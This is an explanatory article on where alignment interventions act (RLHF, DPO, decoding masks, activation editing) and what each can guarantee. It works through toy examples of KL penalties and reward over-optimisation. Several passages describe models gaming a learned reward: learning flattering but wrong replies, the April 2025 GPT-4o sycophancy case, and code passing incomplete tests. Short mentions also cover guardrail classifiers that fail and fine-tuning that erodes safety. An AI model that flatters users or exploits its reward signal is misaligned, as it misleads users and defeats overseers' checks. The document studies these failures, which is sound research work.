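# Where alignment interventions act: fine-tuning from human feedback, control during decoding, and editing of activations

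## The three places where a language model's behaviour can be changed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Software then picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, and it reproduces the patterns of that writing, including unwanted ones. Alignment is the further work of making the model's replies fit human intentions, for example by making it answer honestly or refuse to help with a crime.

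Engineers can change a language model's behaviour in three places. Fine-tuning continues the training and so changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses in all its computations. Decoding control changes how software picks the output, and activation editing changes the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an output. Neither method changes the weights. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sorts existing methods in much the same way, into training-time, output-level and representation-level alignment. It also lists prompt-based control, in which instructions or examples in the input guide the reply. This changes the model's input but not how the model or the decoding works.

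Where an intervention acts largely determines what anyone can prove about the result. For example, a programmer can guarantee that every bracket in generated code closes by enforcing that rule during decoding, whereas further training can only make an unclosed bracket less likely.

### From prompt to text

Generation begins with a tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can take in and put out, typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026) by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues.

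The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state.

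A model's weights are set in training and are the same for every prompt, whereas its activations exist only while it runs and vary with the prompt. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, each of which produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers.

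Attention looks backwards only, which leaves the last position as the only one with access to the whole prompt. From the final activation there, the model computes the logits: one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual form, in which zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting, the temperature:

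pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the same logits give 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the leading token.

A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The software appends the token to the text and repeats the computation until the sampler draws a special end marker or the reply reaches its length limit. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues set out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a reply with probability 0.36. With a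 vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, which is too many to check each one for harm.

### Where each intervention acts, and the access it needs

Fine-tuning happens before the user types anything. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score replies, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that when a program assigns the scores, the weights likewise shift to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

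Every activation and every logit depends on the weights, so the effect of fine-tuning is not limited to the kind of prompt that appeared in training. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and looked at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. On five small open models, this was enough to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, although the letter was unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

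Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a provider willing to run the training, and such providers are becoming harder to find. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also closed it to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, but their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

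Decoding control acts between the logits and the finished reply. Some methods change the token probabilities before sampling. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which presents an engine for structured output, describes the standard technique of setting the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so that softmax gives it a probability of zero. Other methods generate several complete replies and keep one.

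Any customer of a chat service can collect several replies and keep one, given some way of scoring them. Changing token probabilities requires control of the sampler, which outsiders seldom have. Often they cannot even see the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return log-probabilities on request, and those endpoints return only the 5 to 20 highest for each token.

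Activation editing acts inside the model's layers. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the same model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", copies the activation at one layer and one position, and inserts it at the matching place in a new run on the Colosseum prompt. The continuation becomes "Paris". The weights do not change, so the next run without the edit gives "Rome" again. Engineers also edit activations by adding steering vectors, which are directions chosen to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

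Editing activations requires access to the model's hidden states. A model's developer has this access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Lincroft and colleagues got access through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that hosts open models for researchers. Customers of a closed model usually lack it. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that methods working on hidden states or logits often require internals that black-box systems do not expose.

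### Reference model, support and KL divergence

We measure a change in behaviour against a reference model, which is the model before the intervention. In RLHF, this is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier round of training on example answers (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025). For decoding control and activation editing, it is the same model running without them. Suppose a reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after an intervention it answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. The intervention has multiplied the probability of "yes" by 1.6 and that of "no" by 0.4.

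The support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. In the example it contains two replies, and it would still contain both if the probability of "no" fell to one in a billion. Softmax never produces a zero from finite logits. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest still has about two billionths of the top token's probability. Fine-tuning changes logits by finite amounts, so it can make a reply extremely rare but cannot remove it from the support. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Decode-Time Grammars* between prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting, which change probabilities, and masking, which removes outputs from the support.

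Ordinary sampling settings can also reduce the set of tokens that can be sampled. Top-k sampling, for example, draws only from the k most probable tokens. It selects them regardless of content, so a harmful token stays in if it is probable enough.

KL divergence puts a number on how far one distribution has moved from another. For each output y, take the logarithm of its new probability over its reference probability, weight that by the new probability, and add up:

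KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ p_new(y) · ln [p_new(y) / p_ref(y)]

Moving from 50/50 to 80/20 gives a divergence of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. An unchanged model has a divergence of 0. The measure increases far more when a model adds new replies than when it drops old ones, which matters for alignment. A new model that always answers "yes" has a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69, though it never gives the answer that the reference model gave half the time. A new model that gives even a tiny probability to a reply with zero probability under the reference model has an infinite divergence.

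RLHF subtracts a multiple of this KL divergence from the reward during training because, as Chittepu and colleagues explain, maximising the learned reward alone tends to degrade the replies. The penalty keeps a model close to its reference but does not ensure that it is safe. For example, if the probability of a harmful reply rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the probabilities of the other replies fall in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.014.

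### What a guarantee can cover

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. To compare these claims, a reader needs to know which quantity is bounded, for which prompts and under which assumptions, and what testers measured when they tried the method.

Many guarantees for fine-tuning concern an average over a known distribution of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, train a cost model to score the harmfulness of replies, then fine-tune a language model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on the average score. They test the result on held-out prompts and return the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average score stays within the limit. Otherwise, the procedure reports that it found no solution. They prove that the procedure returns a model that breaks the limit with probability at most δ, a tolerance chosen by the user. However, a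 model with an average harm rate of 1% could still behave perfectly on 99 prompts out of 100 and fail every time on the other one, which an attacker could exploit.

A bound that holds for every prompt also covers prompts that an attacker has optimised. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) say that a model has a certificate ε for a reply y if, for every possible prompt x, the probability of y given x is at most ε. In their example, an operator who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one sampled reply from a forbidden set per year needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹. The definition applies to one reply at a time, and a forbidden topic contains too many possible replies to sum over, so in practice they compute certificates for a finite sample of forbidden replies and take the largest.

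Masking can enforce a stronger constraint, one that no output can break. Zhang and colleagues write that if the software tracking the grammar is exact, every completed output conforms to it. This holds for any prompt and any model. The guarantee covers only what a grammar can express, so it can require a well-formed database query but not the right one. Zhang and colleagues add that masking does not ensure that generation ever finishes.

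Nobody has written a formal grammar that defines harm, so methods that target it rely on a learned scorer, and their guarantees hold only if the scorer is right. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to separate safe activations from unsafe ones, and edit an activation when it falls on the unsafe side. They state that their theory holds only if the learned boundary captures the intended property. Chittepu and colleagues' proof about average cost has the same limitation, because the costs come from a learned model.

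*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how demanding that condition is. It applies formal verification to guardrail classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text. At the optimal threshold, its probabilistic certificates covered 90% of the modelled distribution of harmful inputs for a classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one built on BERT. Even classifiers that had held up well under attack had regions where they provably failed.

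These bounds all concern one fixed model. A bound or behaviour is persistent if it survives later changes to the model, and there is good reason to doubt persistence by default. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a set of maths problems breaks a model's safety guardrails. *GradShield* (2026) cites work in which as few as 100 examples, picked as outliers from harmless datasets, pushed a model's weights towards harmful behaviour. Customers may not learn of such changes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and flagged 11 likely changes across the 71 endpoints of a single provider, Chutes.

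Most published evidence on safety methods is instead a measured success rate. Suppose testers send one prompt 1,000 times and see no harmful reply. Nazeri and colleagues apply the standard Clopper-Pearson interval, under which zero failures in n independent samples give an upper limit of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) on the true failure rate. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and n = 1,000, that limit is 0.37%, so a million requests could still produce about 3,700 harmful replies.

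Even this modest bound holds only for one prompt at one setting. In Nazeri and colleagues' illustration, the same model and prompt yielded no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. When sampling finds no harmful replies, it also gives little information about how rare they are, because the lower limit on their rate stays at zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful replies and add up their exact probabilities. This proves that the true rate is at least their sum, provided the judge of harm is correct.

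A success rate over many test prompts has the same weakness on a larger scale. It guarantees an average only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, the judge labels replies correctly, and someone computes the margin of error. It cannot give a bound that holds for every prompt, because an attacker can choose a prompt that was not in the test. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes current defences as mostly empirical for this reason, and instead offers an upper bound on risk that holds with high probability for a given model configuration.

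### One prompt, three replies

A toy case makes the methods comparable. A user shows a model a flawed plan and asks for a verdict. Only three replies are possible, each a single token long, so the probability of a token is also the probability of the whole reply. The reference model distributes its probability as follows, and each reply has a true reward, a number for how good it really is:

| Reply | Probability under the reference model | True reward |
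|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 2 |
| Flattering but wrong | 45% | 1 |
| Harmful | 5% | −2 |

The true rewards are given in this toy case, but in practice engineers have only a reward model's estimates, which can be wrong about any of the three.

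## Fine-tuning from human feedback, step by step

RLHF has three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This recipe was standard when ChatGPT appeared later that year, and newer recipes build on it.

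### Example answers

A newly trained language model continues text, which is often not what the user wants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert gives the typical example of a model that may respond to the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer instead. People write good answers to a wide range of prompts, and training adjusts the weights to make each next token of those answers more probable. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers and compare replies, and its example answers covered about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is usually the reference model.

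### Comparisons and the reward model

People can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one, so the next step is to collect judgements. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs to compare. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can predict their choices.

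To turn choices into scores, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every reply a hidden reward r and makes the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. In the running example, the true reward of the honest reply is 1 higher than that of the flattering reply, so people choose the honest reply 73% of the time. It is 4 higher than that of the harmful reply, so people choose the honest reply over the harmful one 98% of the time.

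The reward model typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Engineers replace its last layer, which produces a logit for every token, with one that produces a single number for the whole reply. They then train it to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where w marks the reply that the person preferred and l the other one:

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

If the reward model gives both replies the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the preferred reply scores 1 point higher and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's, and changes the scores most on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

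The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every reply's score doesn't change it. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself and doesn't show that a reply is safe. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the scores reflected the taste of a few individuals. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of choices in the unseen group, compared with 72.4% in the groups they had trained on. The drop is small, but all the groups came from the same pool of contractors. The paper describes the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly its labellers and researchers.

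### Reward minus a penalty

In the third step, the language model writes its own replies to new prompts and training raises their scores. The goal is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply and β is a positive number that engineers choose. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it pursue reward more freely.

No computer can add up the KL divergence over all possible replies. Instead, the software takes each sampled reply, computes its probability under the new model and under the reference model, and subtracts a penalty from its reward:

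net score = r(x, y) − β · ln [p_new(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm, averaged over many samples, equals the KL divergence. A reply receives a penalty if it is now more probable than it was under the reference model, and a bonus if it is less probable.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty helps preserve the skills learned in supervised fine-tuning, though the paper proves this only for a simplified class of models.

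### How an update changes the weights

Sampling a token is a random choice, so engineers cannot simply differentiate the score of a finished reply with respect to the weights. Policy-gradient methods solve this problem. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model in training. The software samples a reply, computes its net score and subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the average score for that prompt. It then shifts the weights to make the reply more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative:

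gradient = average of (net score − baseline) × ∇ ln p_new(y|x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly increases the quantity after it. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so in this basic form every token shares the credit or blame for the whole reply. If a good answer contains one bad sentence, training on it makes that sentence more probable too.

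In the running example, the model equals the reference model before the first update, so there is no penalty and the average reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 1.35. The honest reply scores 0.65 above this average, the flattering reply 0.35 below it and the harmful reply 3.35 below it. If training could adjust the three logits directly, each would move in proportion to the reply's probability times its reward's difference from the average, which gives +0.325, −0.158 and −0.168. Adding exactly these amounts to the logits would change the probabilities from 50%, 45% and 5% to about 62%, 34% and 4%.

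The harmful reply is by far the worst of the three, but its logit falls only slightly faster than the flattering reply's because the model produces the harmful reply only one time in 20. As the harmful reply becomes rarer, its logit falls even more slowly.

In a real model, an update for one prompt also affects others, and a large step based on a few samples can damage the model. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the model under a clipped objective (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of a sampled reply by more than a set factor in one round.

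OpenAI ran this last step on 31,000 prompts. In blind comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Training also lowered scores on several public language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the updates. The models did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

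### The optimum: old probability times exp(reward/β)

Policy-gradient training approaches its target by small steps, but the target itself has an exact formula. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(p) = Σ p(y) · { r(y) − β ln [p(y) / p_ref(y)] }

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) · ln { p(y) / [p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] }

The products p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

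p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J(p) = β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best model. Under p*, each reply's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). This reweighting is an exponential tilt of the reference model.

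With β = 1 and the true rewards, the running example works out as follows:

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 2 | 7.389 | 3.695 | 75.0% |
| Flattering but wrong | 0.45 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.223 | 24.8% |
| Harmful | 0.05 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.14% |

The products add up to Z = 4.925. The average reward rises from 1.35 to 1.75, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference model. This is the optimum because each of the three replies now has the same net score, ln 4.925, or about 1.59. If one reply had a higher net score than another, moving some probability to it would raise the total.

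The harmful reply is now about 36 times rarer, but the model would still give it about 1,400 times if users sent this prompt a million times. Halving β to 0.5 reduces its probability to 0.003%, but no positive β reduces it to zero. For a probability of one in a billion at β = 1, the reward model would have to score the reply at about −16 instead of −2. By the same formula, a reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

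The formula describes the best of all possible distributions. Training only approximates the tilt, because it stops after a limited number of updates and the model has to use one set of weights for all prompts. Engineers cannot skip training and apply the formula directly, because computing Z exactly would require scoring every possible reply.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train towards the same optimum without a separate reward model. They solve the formula for the reward:

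r(y) = β ln [p*(y) / p_ref(y)] + β ln Z

The value of Z is unknown, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so β ln Z cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces p* with the model in training and minimises

loss = −ln σ( β ln [p_new(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)] − β ln [p_new(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)] )

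This is the reward model's loss again, with β times the log-ratio of new to old probability in place of the reward.

The two routes agree in the running example. At the optimum, the probability of the honest reply rises from 50% to 75.0%, a log-ratio of 0.41, and that of the flattering reply falls from 45% to 24.8%, a log-ratio of −0.59. The log-ratios differ by 1, and σ(1) is 73%, the rate at which people prefer the honest reply.

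Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other. The update is larger for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of film reviews and matched or beat it at summarising posts and answering single questions.

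DPO is simpler to run because training needs no reward model and no new samples. The lack of new samples is also a weakness. Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons between the honest and the flattering reply. A model that gives the honest reply 40% of the time, the flattering reply 13% and the harmful reply 47% has almost the same DPO loss as the optimum above, because the loss depends only on the two replies in the pair. PPO would often sample the harmful reply from such a model and give it a large KL penalty. Adding comparisons that include harmful replies would fix this case, but no dataset includes every bad reply. Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning still do better than simpler alternatives such as DPO, although he says the benefit is hard to quantify.

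### When the reward model is wrong

The rewards so far have been correct, but suppose the reward model scores the flattering reply 3. Ordinary labelling could produce this error. If people choose the flattering reply over the honest one 73% of the time, perhaps because they do not notice the flaw in the plan, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the flattering reply 1 point higher.

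With β = 1, the tilt now gives the honest reply a probability of 29%, the flattering one 71% and the harmful one 0.05%. The average reward-model score rises from 2.25 to 2.71, so training appears to have worked, but the average true reward falls from 1.35 to 1.29.

Varying β shows how this happens:

| Setting | Honest | Flattering | Harmful | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
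|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| β = 4 | 45.6% | 52.7% | 1.7% | 2.46 | 1.41 |
| β = 1 | 29.0% | 70.9% | 0.05% | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.1% | 86.9% | below 0.001% | 2.87 | 1.13 |

A little optimisation helps because it mostly removes harmful replies, which the reward model scores correctly. Once few harmful replies remain, further optimisation mainly replaces honest replies with flattering ones. The reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called reward over-optimisation.

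In a well-known case from April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that a user told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model endorsed the idea. He notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it favours being supportive too heavily over being accurate. Other failures, such as repeating rare tokens that happen to score well, look more like quirks of the reward model.

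### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring the true quality of a language model's outputs throughout training would require a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

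The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b delays the decline. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and training them on more comparisons also improved the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also saw the gold score rise and then fall with best-of-N, which optimises the choice of reply without changing the weights.

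Random noise in the learned score can explain why true quality improves less than the score, but not why true quality falls. If the score equals true quality plus an independent error, selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variances, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, such as errors that get worse in unfamiliar kinds of text.

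Gao and colleagues also found that changing the KL penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. In the table above, β likewise only determines how far along the curve the model ends up. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on their training settings. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include the penalty as of 2026.

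DPO has the same problem, though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that DPO and similar methods fit the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the tendency to write longer replies did not eliminate the problem.

How far a team can safely optimise depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

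√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their model treats the rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of n such draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so each further gain requires a much larger search. The comparisons limit how many replies anyone can rank, and the KL budget limits how strongly the model can favour the best ones. Whichever limit is lower determines the result. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, because a larger budget adds risk without adding any achievable gain.

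Because of the logarithm, a small improvement requires much more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, with noiseless labels, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and the square root of M only 80.3%. The experiment is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They tested the exponential tilt by reweighting 8,192 sampled replies per prompt, without training a language model, so the results don't include errors that arise in training.

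### Repeating the loop

Teams can also use iterated RLHF, in which they collect new comparisons of the trained model's own replies, retrain the reward model on them and optimise again. The new comparisons give the reward model examples of replies it had scored too highly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a language model of 410 million parameters, with simulated labellers. After the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every design tested.

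The best design pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted each round from the supervised model. Continuing from the previous round's model was risky because later rounds often failed to repair a model that was already over-optimised. Restarting avoids this but discards whatever the model gained in the previous round, except what it can relearn from the new reward model.

The loop can also make the reward model's errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan analyse how the language model shapes the reward model's future training data, an influence that standard training ignores because it treats the reward model as fixed. The language model moves towards replies that the reward model overrates, and the next reward model then trains mostly on such replies, which can reinforce the error. They call this alignment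 collapse, and in their small simulations it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses the term differently, for safety lost in later fine-tuning.

Their remedy adds a term to the reward that discourages replies likely to distort the next reward model. They tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and had another model compare the answers to 817 questions. When the method had access to the simulated labeller's true preferences, it won 63% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without that access, as in practice, it won 55%, and nearly half of the comparisons were ties. The mathematical analysis also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which is not true of large neural networks.

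Wolf and colleagues' results are more encouraging, and part of the difference may be that their best design pools old and new comparisons. This keeps ordinary replies in the training data, so exploited replies cannot dominate it. Both experiments used simulated labellers, whose preferences are correct by definition. They therefore measure how far a learned reward departs from its labeller's preferences, but cannot detect a bias in the preferences themselves, such as a human taste for flattery. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends checking a finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests as well as its reward score.

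### AI feedback, written principles and checkable rewards

Leading laboratories now combine human comparisons with other sources of reward. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not publish their full training process, but several laboratories have described theirs.

A language model can take over much of the labelling. Developers write down the principles a good reply should follow, and the model compares replies against them. Rafailov and colleagues describe early work in which the only human supervision for harmlessness was a written rubric. More recent rubrics list criteria for a single prompt. Labelling with a model makes feedback cheaper and the standard explicit, but the AI judge can be wrong. The trained model then learns to favour whatever the judge overrates, as it does with a reward model.

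For some tasks, a program can score outputs without human judgment, by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide also describes this kind of scoring. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used it on a large scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It first fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving. Next it collected about 800,000 filtered examples, roughly a quarter of them general queries, and fine-tuned on those. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models trained on preferences.

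In 2026, several laboratories began training separate specialist models for different skills, then combining them by training one final model to imitate them. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

Checkable rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but only on tasks that a program can check. No program can check whether feedback on a user's plan is tactful and honest. Even where a checker exists, its tests may leave out a case, and training then rewards code that fails on that case as highly as code that handles it.

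## What fine-tuning can and cannot guarantee

Fine-tuning makes harmful replies rarer but never impossible, because the exponential tilt only rescales probabilities the reference model already assigns. A guarantee for a fine-tuned model can therefore only limit how often something happens. The strongest limit so far is on the average harmfulness of a model's replies, and it comes from a test engineers run after training.

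### A limit on average harm

In ordinary RLHF, a single reward covers everything people care about, so a reply can make up for some harm by being very helpful. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately. People compare replies once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and engineers use the helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model and the harmfulness comparisons to train a cost model. They then try to maximize the language model's average reward while keeping its average cost at or below 0.

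In practice, the software maximises reward − λ · cost, raising λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it once the average is under. This procedure does not check whether the finished model meets the limit on new prompts. High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds that check.

Engineers first split the prompts into a training set and a smaller test set that they keep out of training. One of the experiments used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. They then train a candidate model under a stricter limit than the one they need:

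average cost + k · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the tolerated average cost, which is 0 or lower. The extra term makes the requirement deliberately stricter, because training checks the cost on the same data repeatedly and a model can overfit to those prompts, then fail on new ones. Chittepu and colleagues set k to twice the margin of error of the later safety test plus four times the margin of error of a single training batch. With 4,000 test prompts, batches of 64 and a tolerance δ of 10%, k is about 0.7, so the average cost has to be about 0.7 standard deviations below the limit.

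In the safety test, the candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the replies, and the software computes

upper limit = average cost + t · s / √m

where m is the number of replies, s is the standard deviation of their costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.28 for large m and δ = 10%). If the upper limit is no higher than τ, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the team decides what to do, for example to keep the old model.

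Suppose τ is 0 and a candidate's replies have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 4. With 4,000 test replies, the upper limit is −0.1 + 0.08 = −0.02, and the model passes. With 1,000 replies and the same average, the upper limit is +0.06, and the outcome is "no solution found".

By the theorem, the procedure has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ. It can return such a model only if the computed upper limit falls below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ for a valid confidence limit. The proof does not depend on how the candidate was produced, so the same test would give the same guarantee for a model with a steering vector or a special decoding rule, as long as the test prompts were new. The pessimistic training only makes a candidate more likely to pass.

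δ bounds the share of all training runs that return an unsafe model, including runs that return no model. The chance that a model which passed is unsafe can be much higher than δ. Suppose δ is 10% and a poor training recipe always produces models slightly over the limit. Up to 10% of them will pass by luck, and every model that passes will be unsafe. The theorem still holds, because at least 90% of the runs end without a model.

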